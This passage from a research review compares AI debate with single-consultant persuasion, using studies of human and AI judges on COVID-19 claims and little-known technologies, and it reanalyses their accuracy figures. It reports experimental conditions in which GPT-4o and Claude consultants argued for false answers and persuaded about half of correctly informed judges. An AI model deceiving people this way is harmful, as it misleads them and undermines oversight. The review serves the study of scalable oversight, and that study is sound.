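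The researchers used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p-true − p-false). The score also depends on the starting belief, since the question that starts at 70 and 30 scores 0.80 with no persuasion and 0.65 after equally strong arguments.

### Human judges with known starting beliefs

Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their judges had no strong opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited judges who did have strong opinions about the topic, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as the persuader. Judges recorded an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 per cent with consultancy.

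The published results for consultancy make it possible to calculate how each side did.

| | Consultant defends the true answer | Consultant defends the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who agreed beforehand | 61.9% | 39.1% |
| Judges who agreed afterwards | 83.9% | 62.6% |
| Change in points | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| Headroom share | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.17 | 0.96 |

The true side finished 21 points ahead, but it had started 23 points ahead. The false side therefore did slightly better when measured by change in points, while the true side did better when measured by headroom share or log-odds. As in the quiz experiments, the result depends on the measure used.

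The comparison is fairer if it includes only consultants who opposed the judge's first answer. Truthful consultants changed the minds of 75 per cent of judges who were wrong, while deceptive ones changed the minds of 51 per cent of judges who were right. The 95 per cent interval for this 24-point gap is roughly 12 to 36, assuming sessions are independent. Some of the gap may come from judges drifting toward the truth whichever side the consultant argued. Even when the consultant agreed with them, 19 per cent of judges who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 10 per cent of those who were right. The judges who were wrong may have had second thoughts, or the consultant's defence of a false answer may have exposed its weaknesses.

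Debate had a clearer truth advantage, at every level of starting confidence.

| Judge's starting confidence | Wrong judges who became right | Right judges who became wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 61.5% | 11.8% | 50 points |
| 40–70% | 50.0% | 20.2% | 30 points |
| 70–100% | 33.3% | 13.1% | 20 points |

This is the strongest evidence from human judges that debate favours the truth beyond the advantage it had at the start, because the judges in each row began about equally confident. But the bands of starting confidence are wide, and the published figures imply only about 60 debates in the lowest one. Each person also judged several claims.

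The advantage was largest among unsure judges, whereas Jones and colleagues found it mainly among confident listeners. One possible reason is that a listener who hears only one persuader must find the flaws in a false argument herself, while in a debate an opponent points them out. The debaters here could also cite relevant sources, which may have given the true side more evidence to use.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues removed most of the average difference in starting belief between true and false answers by balancing judges whose general beliefs about ten little-known technologies were correct against judges whose beliefs were incorrect. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each participant judged only one question. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could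 easily be due to chance.

The difference between those changes is 19 points, but about 10 of them come from the debate group's lower starting accuracy. Final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate, with a calculated 95 per cent interval from about −6 to 24. If the debate group started low partly by chance, some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. The result supports a benefit from debate but is weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy.

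### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give AI judges a correct or incorrect general belief before they read the debates. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer.

| Assigned belief | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91% to 93% | 92% to 75% |
| Incorrect | 13% to 8% | 11% to 21% |

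In debate, judges' starting beliefs almost completely decided their verdicts. Judges read the same arguments and were right 93 or 8 per cent of the time, depending on what their instructions had told them to believe. This effect isn't visible in average accuracy, which only moved from 52 to 51 per cent. Consultancy changed more judges' minds than debate did, but more often for the worse.

Other models responded differently. Among judges with incorrect beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17 to 6 per cent. It isn't clear how much these judges were weighing evidence, because a model instructed to hold a belief may keep defending it just to follow instructions.

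Without assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both started at about 85 per cent accuracy. Debate lowered Claude's accuracy to 79 per cent, a change that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068), and raised GPT-5.2's to 90 per cent (p = 0.044). Because the models started at similar accuracy, a difference in headroom is unlikely to explain these results. The two models more likely handled the arguments differently.
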